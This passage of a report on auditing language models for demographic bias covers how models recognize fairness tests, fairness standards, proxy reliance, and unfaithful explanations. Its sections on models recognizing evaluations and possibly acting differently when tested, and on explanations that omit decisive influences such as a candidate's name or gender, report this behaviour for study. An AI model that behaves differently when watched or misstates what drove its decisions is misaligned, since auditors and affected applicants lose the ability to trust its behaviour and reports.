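Lukk suggested that models might split money equally in transparent tests because they recognize that they are being tested for bias. If so, an audit could miss discrimination that occurs in real use.

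Models can often identify tests when asked. Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 records of conversations and tasks from 61 sources and asked models which were evaluations and which came from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results by how often a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would give 0.50. The best of the nine models achieved 0.83 overall, and results reached 0.95 on agent tasks.

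Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and 746 records. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind certain programming and office tasks, it classified at most 5% of them as evaluations, but when they asked about the origin of the same tasks, it classified more than 89% as evaluations. They also found that models were more likely to judge an interaction to be real use if a Claude model had written the responses in it. Models may therefore be reacting partly to writing style, which matters for audits that use résumés written by another model.

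Vohra and Ravikiran asked their five models about the hiring, lending and triage requests. In a new session, they showed a model one of its own requests and asked what the request was for. One version offered five possible answers, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias". Another let the model answer in its own words, and a program searched the answers for keywords. The table shows how often the models identified a fairness test, and how often they had given every candidate the same rank:

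| What differed within the list | All candidates tied | Fairness test, chosen from five answers | Fairness test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race signaled by the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and the application's quality (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with names from one group (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

When given five possible answers, the models chose "a test of fairness" for most of the disguised lists, but they chose it even more often for the placebo lists, which contained no racial comparison. Offering that answer apparently led many models to choose it. The rates for disguised lists ranged from 33% for Qwen3.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3.

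The 2% figure could be too low because a model might suspect a test without mentioning it, and the researchers had not checked the keyword search against human judgment. They treat the two figures as upper and lower limits. In both versions, transparent tests are easy to recognize, so disguising an audit partly hides its purpose.

### Do models hide their preferences?

Recognizing a test when asked is different from acting on that recognition. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) studied how signs of a test affect the pronouns six open models choose for a person with, say, long hair. Some prompts mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, and others did neither. On average, these differences in the prompt moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another. The models used "they" more and "he" less when a prompt looked like a test of gender bias.

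The experiment shows that such prompts can change the measured bias, but not that the models were hiding anything. Asking which "gendered pronoun" comes to mind is a different question from asking which word does, so a different answer may be appropriate. Gao and Kreiss use "testing mode" only as a name for the change in behavior and make no claim about what happens inside the model.

Experiments that change a model's internal numbers provide more direct evidence that recognizing a test can affect behavior. Li and colleagues report that several research groups found internal signals associated with recognizing a test, and that altering these signals changed how models behaved on safety tests. Those experiments did not involve hiring or aid, so they don't show whether recognition changes the effect of an applicant's name.

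Lukk offers two explanations for the equal splits besides recognition. The prompts may resemble bias tests that the models saw in training, or the models may be right to treat identical appeals equally. Lukk argues that the pattern is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical appeals gave different reasons for the hardship. But unlike a name, the reason for someone's hardship can affect how much help they deserve.

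Vohra and Ravikiran made a fairer comparison by changing a hobby, which is as irrelevant as a name, in otherwise identical applications. The models tied those candidates every time too, so they may just have been following the instruction that allows ties, even when the names suggested different races. But the models also took the hobby lists for fairness tests, as they did every list with identical applications, so the data cannot show whether the instruction or recognition of a test caused the ties.

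A tie is also weak evidence of what the model would do with applicants who differ, which is the usual situation for an employer. The disguised tests cover that case, and in hiring their results are consistent with a ranking penalty for Black names of at most 0.052 places. Any hidden preference against those names in these five models would therefore have to be very small or appear only under other conditions. Vohra and Ravikiran did not ask the models to divide money, the task with the largest contrast between transparent and disguised tests in Lukk's study, so their results don't show whether models would divide a bonus or a training budget unequally among employees.

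An auditor could test whether recognizing a test affects the model's recommendations by adding a sentence to a random half of the prompts that says the request is a fairness test, while keeping the applications the same. If the gap between names were smaller in that half, the sentence would be the cause. However, the model might not believe the sentence. It might also treat the sentence as an instruction to be fair, so the auditor would also need a version that asks for fairness without mentioning a test.

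## When a changed recommendation is an error

An audit can establish that a name changed a model's recommendation, but not whether the change was a mistake. Auditors usually get from the first claim to the second with a short argument:

1. The two candidates are alike in everything relevant to the decision.
2. The model treated them differently.
3. Candidates who are alike in everything relevant should get the same treatment.

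If all three premises are true, the model's treatment of the candidates was unjustified. Few people would dispute any of the premises for the résumés of Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, but each can be false in other cases.

### The argument from identical candidates

An audit tests only the second premise. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 language models choose between a man and a woman based on documents such as op-eds, mortgage applications and staff evaluations. The two documents differed, but each model saw the pair again with the names and gender labels swapped, so men and women had the same documents overall. When being chosen was good for the person, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions. When it was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction, they chose the man in 51.3%. These figures support the premise for the decisions as a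 whole, but not for any single one. In the favorable scenarios, the models also chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time, so the order could have decided any one case.

When an auditor changes only a person's sex, the first premise amounts to the claim that sex is irrelevant to the decision. That is easy to accept for an op-ed, but it is often false in medicine. Doctors commonly define anemia as a hemoglobin level below 13 grams per deciliter in men and below 12 in women. If a patient's level is 12.5 and the auditor changes only the sex in the record, the model should recommend follow-up for the man but not for the woman. If it gives both the same answer, it is wrong about one of them. An auditor who counted every changed answer as bias would penalize the correct advice.

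A fact can also be relevant and still act as a proxy for race. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 8%. Two applicants have the same income and credit score, but 6% of such borrowers default in the first applicant's postcode and 9% in the second's. A model that approves only the first applicant is using a fact that predicts default. But suppose equal numbers of people apply from each postcode, and 20% of applicants in the first are Black and 80% in the second, with the rest white. The lender then approves 20% of Black applicants and 80% of white ones.

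The postcode may predict default only because it is correlated with something closer to the cause. Suppose applicants with savings default 4% of the time and those without savings 12%, wherever they live. If 75% of applicants in the first postcode and 37.5% in the second have savings, the default rates are 6% and 9%. Once the lender knows whether an applicant has savings, the postcode doesn't improve the prediction. A lender that doesn't ask about savings refuses everyone in the second postcode, including the 37.5% who are less likely to default than the average borrower it approves.

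People with identical files can also differ in risk if one group's records are worse. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups have a family history of a certain cancer, and this history raises their own risk from 3% to 12%. A hospital recorded the history of everyone in group A who has one, but missed two thirds of those in group B. Of every 100 people in group B, 90 have files that list no family history, but 20 of those 90 have one. The average risk for the 90 is (70 × 3 + 20 × 12)/90 = 5%, compared with 3% for people in group A with the same file. If the hospital screens everyone with a risk above 4%, a model that corrects for the missing records should recommend screening people with this file only if they are in group B. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Zink and colleagues as evidence that medical models that ignore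 race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities than models that use it.

The patients in that example were not alike, so the example does not conflict with the argument's third premise. Compensating people for a disadvantage does, as when a university favors applicants from a group it long excluded to make up for the exclusion, without expecting better work from them. Experiments on models cannot settle the long dispute Rozado describes over whether institutions should treat individuals the same whatever their group, or whether fairness sometimes requires treating them differently to make outcomes more equal.

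### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Under US discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026).

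A lender risks a claim of disparate treatment if its model lowers an applicant's rating when the input identifies the applicant as Black. A name swap can provide evidence for that claim. A lender that uses postcodes without regard to race could face only a claim of disparate impact, but choosing postcodes to exclude Black applicants would also be disparate treatment.

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from its equal credit rules, effective July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). In October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued over the change (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). In employment, the Justice Department's opinion against the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines binds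 only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green. Private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

### Four standards for using an attribute

People who disagree about such cases often hold different standards for when a model may use an attribute such as race or sex. The simplest standard is that the attribute should never affect the recommendation. Most name-swap audits are based on this standard, and Rozado's advice to hide gender and ethnicity from models follows from it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as bias. The standard is popular partly because it is easy to test with a swap. But it makes the correct advice about anemia an error, and it does not cover the postcode case because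 it applies only to the attribute itself.

Other researchers define fairness by the paths through which an attribute may affect a decision. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a strict version. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group and had everything that depends on group membership changed too. If a woman would have had a longer career as a man, and the model rewards long careers, its decision is unfair to her under this definition even if the model never learns her sex. Path-specific fairness is more lenient because it lets the decision depend on some things that group membership affects, such as qualifications.

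Yu and colleagues apply path-specific fairness to hiring. They count education and work experience as the permitted path, which they call business necessity. They count names and addresses as the forbidden one, which they call redlining, after the practice of denying services to certain neighborhoods. To separate the two, they generated about 60,800 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education and experience vary with race, sex and age roughly as they do among real workers. Suppose a model gives these average scores:

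| | Group B's names and addresses | Group A's names and addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's qualifications | 60 | 61 |
| Group A's qualifications | 64 | 66 |

The gap between the groups is 66 − 60 = 6 points. Qualifications account for 4 points when measured with group B's names and addresses and 5 when measured with group A's, an average of 4.5. Names and addresses account for the other 1.5 points, and only those 1.5 points would be an error. This result depends on which facts the auditor permits to affect the recommendation, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible. For example, one group may have fewer years of experience because earlier employers discriminated against it.

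Under an evidential standard, a model should rely on a fact in proportion to how much the fact predicts. Wu and Xiao (2026) built an audit around this standard in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. They do not claim that a model that meets the standard is fair or lawful.

Finally, some people judge a model by its outcomes. Defenders of disparate-impact law, for example, object to a large gap in approvals that has no business justification. Wang and colleagues suggest taking guidance from the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged."

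Anyone who holds this standard still has to choose which outcomes matter, because they can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 30 of 100 in group B. A model approves 50 people in group A, of whom 40 would repay, and 25 in group B, of whom 20 would repay. In both groups, 80% of the approved applicants would repay, and the model approves two thirds of the applicants who would repay. But it approves 10 of the 40 people in group A who would default (25%) and only 5 of the 70 in group B (7%). When the groups repay at different rates, a model that approves some people who would repay and some who would default cannot make all three rates equal across the groups.

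The table applies the four standards to the earlier cases:

| Standard | Different anemia advice by sex | Refusing a loan because of postcode | Extra screening where records are worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the attribute | Error | Allowed | Error |
| Permitted paths only | Allowed if sex may affect how the model reads a blood test | Error if addresses are a forbidden path | Allowed if the model may correct for poor records |
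| In proportion to evidence | Correct | Correct, unless the lender knows about savings | Correct |
| Acceptable outcomes | Correct if it improves patients' health | Error if the gap in approvals is too large | Correct if it finds more cancers early |

### Tests of difference awareness

A model that always treats groups the same passes every swap test. Wang and colleagues built a test of 16,000 multiple-choice questions, in eight sets, that such a model would fail. For half the questions in each set, the right answer treats two groups differently. One question describes a clothing store that bans employees from wearing anything on their heads, and asks which item the store might refuse to allow at an interview. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice.

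The researchers calculate two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference for which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness penalizes a model for picking a group when it should treat the groups the same. It is the number of correct picks divided by the sum of the correct picks and these mistaken picks. If a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions with a difference, and picks a group in 200 of 1,000 questions without one, it scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 for contextual awareness.

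Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. Telling models to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, one model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to avoid bias, it answered that neither sex was.

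Four of the sets cover facts and four cover values, where the "right" answer is open to dispute. One question is whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of Black or white Americans among postsecondary teachers. The expected answer is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented, but an opponent of affirmative action would reject it. Wang and colleagues therefore let users choose the sets whose values fit their purpose.

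Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four sets about values. They had each model first decide whether group membership should matter and then answer the question. Of the five methods they compared, this one produced the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. They conclude that models may be able to recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler.

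However, the models' first decisions were often poor. Group membership should have mattered in half the questions in each set, but GPT-5.6-Luna decided it mattered in 96.7% of the questions about affirmative action and 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation. In two of the four sets, replacing the first decisions with deliberately wrong ones barely changed the final answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push toward treating groups differently, rather than better judgment about when to do so.

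### Comparing reliance with evidence

Wu and Xiao measured how much a model relies on a fact and how much it should. They used simulated patients so that they could write the formula for each patient's risk. Each prompt described two patients with a few numeric fields and asked which should have priority. Two thirds of the fields, the task fields, always contributed to risk. The rest were proxies, whose values tended to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentioned. Wu and Xiao varied how much the proxies added to risk, starting from zero.

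The study tested four models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.7-max, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the main comparison, the prompt included eighty example patients with their risk scores, so a model could infer which fields mattered.

For each of 99 pairs of patients, the researchers made two versions of one patient, called the target. In one version, the proxies had the values the target would have in the first group, and in the other, the values the target would have in the second. The researchers changed nothing else about either patient and presented each version of the pair in both orders. The proxy-specific effect is the resulting change in how often the model chooses the target. For example, if a model chose the target in 130 of 198 answers with one group's proxy values and in 88 of 198 with the other's, the effect would be 42/198, or about 21 percentage points.

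Wu and Xiao compared this effect with two references that went through the same replacements:

- The full-information reference chooses the patient with the higher risk according to the true formula.
- The reference learner is a Bayesian linear regression, a statistical method that starts with a rough assumption about each field's weight and updates it from data. It uses the same eighty examples as the language model, so its effect indicates how much reliance those examples support.

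A model's reliance counts as excessive if its effect is clearly larger than the reference's, and as a shortfall if it is clearly smaller. When the proxies added nothing to risk, the full-information reference had an effect of exactly zero, and with twelve fields the learner's average effect was also zero. The models' effects were 21 points for Sonnet, 24 for DeepSeek, 25 for Qwen and 29 for GPT. Because the proxies tracked the hidden group, the models favored one group with no basis in the patients' risk, even though they were not given group membership.

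The researchers then made the proxies more predictive in steps, which raised the learner's effect from zero to 23 points. To measure how well the models followed, they fitted this line:

model's effect = a + b × learner's effect

A slope b of 1 would mean the model adjusted as much as the learner did, and a slope of 0 that it did not adjust at all. For Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen together, the slope was 0.05 (90% interval −0.04 to 0.13). At that slope, the model's effect rises by only about 1 point when the learner's rises by 23. A repeated measurement of GPT gave a slope of 0.28 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.53), which is still far from 1.

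DeepSeek's results show why the reference matters:

| Proxies | DeepSeek's effect | Learner's effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to risk | 24 points | 0 points | +24 points |
| Add the most to risk | 21 points | 23 points | −2 points |

An auditor who recorded only how often the decision changed would report nearly the same bias in both rows. But the 24 points are nearly all excess, while the 21 points are close to what the evidence warrants. DeepSeek gave the proxies about the same weight in both rows, and that weight was nearly right in the 21-point row only because the proxies happened to be stronger evidence there.

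Accuracy is a poor indicator of this problem. With six fields, two sets of examples produced similar error rates in Sonnet (27.3% and 25.8%) but opposite proxy-specific effects (+10.1 and −8.1 points).

### Ordered and arbitrary labels

Part of the excess came from how the prompt displayed the proxies. Wu and Xiao divided the values of each proxy into four equally common ranges and labeled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information about the patients, so the evidence supported the same reliance on each. With eighty examples and proxies that added nothing to risk, the effects in percentage points were:

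| Model | Ordered labels | Arbitrary labels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

The models apparently treated a higher level as a sign of greater need, even though the examples did not support this. DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance, and GPT's figures combine two runs because single runs varied widely. Income bands, credit tiers and neighborhood deprivation scores are also ordered and often correlate with race. An auditor can replace such levels with arbitrary codes and check whether the model relies less on the variable.

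In prompts without examples, labeling the same numbers as neighborhood and occupation data instead of biomarkers also lowered Sonnet's effect by 20.7 points and DeepSeek's by 6.6. Some of that change may be reasonable, since a higher "community health index" suggests that a patient needs less help.

### A test on real records

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on hospital records of patients with diabetes from 1999 to 2008. The model chose which of two discharged patients to call first. The researchers built the outcome rule from nine clinical fields, using records of which patients returned to the hospital within thirty days. The patient's type of insurance and source of admission had no weight in the rule and served as the proxies for race. The prompt never mentioned race. The researchers replaced the target's proxies with values typical of similar patients of the other race (Black or white).

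Over 1,200 pairs, this changed Sonnet's choices by 0.2 percentage points on average (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). The learner's effect was 1.3 points, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Sonnet might have been ignoring these fields, so the researchers ran a positive control, a test in which an effect should appear. They switched the target's insurance from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. They also changed the outcome rule so that Medicaid patients had a higher risk. The effect was 10.4 points for the full-information reference and 40.3 points (38.0 to 42.8) for Sonnet, almost four times as large.

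Sonnet can therefore use a patient's insurance, and in this test it gave insurance far too much weight. The main result is harder to explain. The replacement left the target's categories unchanged in 821 of the 1,200 pairs, but even in the other 379, the effect was only 0.5 points. Insurance types have no natural order, so a small effect would fit the results for arbitrary labels. But the positive control also made a stronger change to different combinations of categories, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

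### When no reliable reference exists

Wu and Xiao knew how much weight the simulated fields should have because they had written the formula. An employer has no such formula for who will do a job well. It could fit one to past records, but the result may predict poorly. Given one patient who returned to the hospital and one who did not, the rule for hospital returns ranked the returning patient higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reference also depends on the statistical method, and Wu and Xiao describe their learner as one possible standard.

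An organization that has a scoring rule can put it in the prompt. When Wu and Xiao gave Sonnet the exact weight of each field, its errors nearly disappeared and the proxy-specific effect was exactly zero.

Recorded outcomes may also contain past bias. Suppose two groups of employees do equally good work, but managers have rated group B 5 points lower. A regression fitted to those ratings will predict lower scores for people whose neighborhood or college is common in group B. An auditor who used the regression as the reference would call that penalty warranted and would fault a model for ignoring neighborhood and college. Lending records are also incomplete, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

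A field that predicts the outcome may still be off limits. US lenders may not use race, for example, so any reliance on it is an error, and the auditor needs no statistical reference. For postcodes, the audit could show whether a model acts as if default rates differ by 3 percentage points, as they do in the earlier example, or by 10. Lawmakers and courts decide whether the lender may act on the 3-point difference.

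## Stated reasons compared with measured causes

When an employer asks a model why it rejected an applicant, the model generates a new text that may not describe what produced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the decision and the explanation as separate outputs. Each depends on the prompt and on influences that nobody can observe, such as tendencies from training, so a model can give a plausible reason for a decision it reached in another way. To check a stated reason, an auditor changes part of the prompt and compares the effect on the decision with the model's explanation.

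Asking for reasons can also change the decision. Across the 18 models in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asking for a rationale tended to increase bias in hiring. In the hotel audit by Baig and colleagues, the measured effects changed by at most 0.8 percentage points when the prompt asked for the reason before the choice instead of after. An auditor should therefore measure effects with the same prompt format that produced the reasons.

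### Comparing two rankings

The auditor ranks the attributes by their measured effects, ranks them again by how often the model cites them, and correlates the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the formula is:

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of attributes and d is the difference between an attribute's two ranks. The table combines the measured effects from the hotel audit with invented citation rates:

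| Attribute | Largest effect, in points | Rank | Share of reasons citing it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 31.6 | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| Price | 30.0 | 2 | 80% | 2 |
| Eco-certification | 11.6 | 3 | 40% | 3 |
| Number of reviews | 8.3 | 4 | 30% | 4 |
| List position | 3.7 | 5 | 0% | 8 |
| Chain or independent | 1.8 | 6 | 20% | 5 |
| Date of latest review | 1.6 | 7 | 10% | 6 |
| Responds to reviews | 0.1 | 8 | 5% | 7 |

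The squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/504 = 0.86, even though the model never cites list position. If position had the third-largest effect and the model still never cited it, the correlation would be 0.64.

Baig and colleagues used keywords to find the attributes cited in 35,223 reasons. The correlation between how often a model cited each attribute and the attribute's measured importance ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models, with a median of about 0.69. With only eight attributes, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so many of the individual results could be due to chance. The mismatches for specific attributes are more informative. No model cited list position in more than 0.7% of its reasons, although position accounted for 4.1% of the attributes' total measured importance. One model mentioned the hotel's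 brand in 55% of its reasons, but brand accounted for only 2.0% of importance across the models.

Gillani and Baig made the same comparison with 21,143 reasons for choosing a physician. Ratings appeared in 57% to 91% of the models' reasons and fees in 42% to 56%. Gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03%, although the names changed the models' choices.

### How often should a model mention the name?

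An attribute with a small average effect may have decided only a few of the choices, and explanations of the other choices can omit it without being false. In the physician audit, a female name raised the chance of a recommendation by 2.5 percentage points, from about 18.8% to 21.3%. So at least 2.5/21.3 = 12% of the recommended women would not have been recommended under a male name. For most of the others, an explanation that omits gender could be correct.

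But those 12% make up about 6% of all recommendations. If the models had cited gender whenever it was decisive, they would have cited it about 200 times as often as they did. This assumes that each choice would have had a definite outcome under the other name. If a female name only slightly raised many physicians' chances, it would be harder to identify which explanations should have mentioned gender.

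Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning that models gave for individual decisions in their realistic hiring prompts. Where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed significant gaps, they searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, which has a trained reasoning mode, on the 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal had flipped the decision. Again, they found no acknowledgment of either attribute.

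This is stronger evidence than an average, because the decision had changed in every case. Some of the changes may still have been noise, and the true rate of mentions could be as high as about 5% even though none appeared in 63 cases. The prompts also warned against discrimination, which may have discouraged the models from mentioning race. In the open models, neutralizing the internal numbers associated with race and gender usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point. This is evidence that demographic information was a cause of the gaps in those models, but the researchers could not run the test on the commercial models whose reasoning they had read.

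### Editing one concept at a time

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared the causes of a model's answers to individual questions with the reasons the model gave. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

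The full method has four steps:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and possible alternative values.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question to change or remove one concept.
3. The tested model answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. GPT-4o judges which concepts each explanation presents as influences.

The researchers measure a concept's causal effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if an edit leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged:

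effect = Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y))

P(y) is the probability of answer y before the edit and P′(y) is the probability afterwards. Swapping the genders in the nursing question gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. If there are several edits, the researchers average their effects. They compare this effect with the share of explanations that cite the concept, which is zero for gender. The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between effects and citation rates across the question's concepts.

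Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so the researchers fit a statistical model to all the questions together. They assume that similar concepts, such as those about social identity, have effects of similar size.

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions from BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes. One question describes a rich man double-checking an oven's temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asks who is "generally incompetent". The model can also answer that this is undetermined. For two of the models, the results were:

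| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The activity they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 for faithfulness, although it almost never cited wealth, the second-largest influence on its answers. GPT-4o, which scored −0.34, nearly always answered that the matter was undetermined, citing the ambiguity of the men's actions. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. The influence it left unmentioned may therefore have been training to avoid stereotypes rather than prejudice against either man.

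The method also found omissions unrelated to social groups. In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32). The model never cited mental state as a reason but always cited vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. These results come from small samples, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in the edits. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated.

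### Searching for unmentioned influences

An auditor may not think of every influence worth testing. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for hiring, loans and university admissions:

1. They sort the applications into ten groups and show three from each to a language model, which proposes features that might affect the decision. It never sees the audited model's answers.
2. A model writes versions of each application with more and with less of the feature, and another looks for unintended changes, a check that removed 42% of the proposed features.
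3. They drop features that the audited model already cites as reasons in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. They compare the decisions on the two versions. McNemar's test checks whether significantly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other, with a correction for the number of features.
5. They read the reasoning behind the flipped decisions and drop any feature cited in more than 30% of the responses.

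Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave a minority religion rather than a majority one. Over 2,500 applications, about 93 more decisions flipped in favor of the minority religion than against it. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The study counts a factor as "unmentioned" if the model seldom mentions it, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

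The search also found influences that the researchers had not proposed. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, favored Spanish speakers by 4 points for a job with no stated Spanish requirement. Two Gemma models favored formally written loan applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

To test the method, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favor or penalize certain features, and either to hide or to state these preferences. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. It can miss any influence that the first model does not propose. It also counts a feature as mentioned even when the audited model dismisses it, so a model that falsely denied an influence could escape detection. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one racial feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but in loan decisions it sometimes called such features irrelevant.

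### Newer reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length does not necessarily make its explanations more complete. On the loan applications, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unmentioned influences in QwQ-32B as in a related model without that training.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps another model predict what the first will do in a similar case. For example, if predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the explanation would have removed 6 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explanations removed 11% to 37% of the error. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some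 knowledge of how they make decisions. More reasoning brought little further improvement.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. But sensitive attributes were generally not the main problem. In a task about predicting people's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when education changed, but no more likely when sex or race changed. This pattern is more consistent with difficulty describing complicated decisions than with an attempt to hide bias.

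Models can also cite facts that often do not change their decisions. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged an increased probability in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. This is not necessarily an error, because a model can consider a fact that is too weak to change the outcome. It is more serious when a model's explanation omits something that did change its decision. Changing how a report was framed reversed half to four fifths of a selected set of decisions, but models acknowledged the framing in only 20% to 68% of their explanations.

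### Omission, ignorance and rationalization

If a name affects a model's recommendation but the model never mentions it, the model may be able to report the name's influence but leave it out, may be unable to report it, or may be giving a reason that did not affect the decision. These possibilities require different tests.

Sampling a model's explanations repeatedly can reveal an influence that a single explanation omits. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) added hints to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, three small models failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. The researchers then sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A model that mentions the hint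 in 13% of its explanations would reach that rate, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. An auditor could therefore discover an influence that most users, who see one explanation, would miss. More attempts hardly helped for hints placed in metadata.

An auditor can test for ignorance by asking the model how much weight it gives each attribute. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, such as between apartments, according to randomly generated weights that the training examples never stated. The weights the models reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with those they used. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for choices outside that training. These models could therefore report some of what drove their decisions, but they left out or misreported a lot. Someone auditing a hiring model should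 also ask about attributes that have no effect, in case the model reports using every attribute on the list.

The easiest way to detect rationalization is to change the reason the model gave. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among several people or films and say what a rejected option's profile lacked. Rastogi then added either the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and asked again. In one set of three models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. A second set showed no clear difference, so the evidence that the stated reasons mattered is mixed.

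A stated reason can also affect the decision and still be a rationalization if the model applies it only to some people. Suppose a model rejects Lakisha Washington for a gap in employment but accepts Emily Walsh with the same gap. Removing the gap might get Lakisha accepted, but it would have counted against only one of them. The auditor therefore has to change the name and the gap both separately and together.

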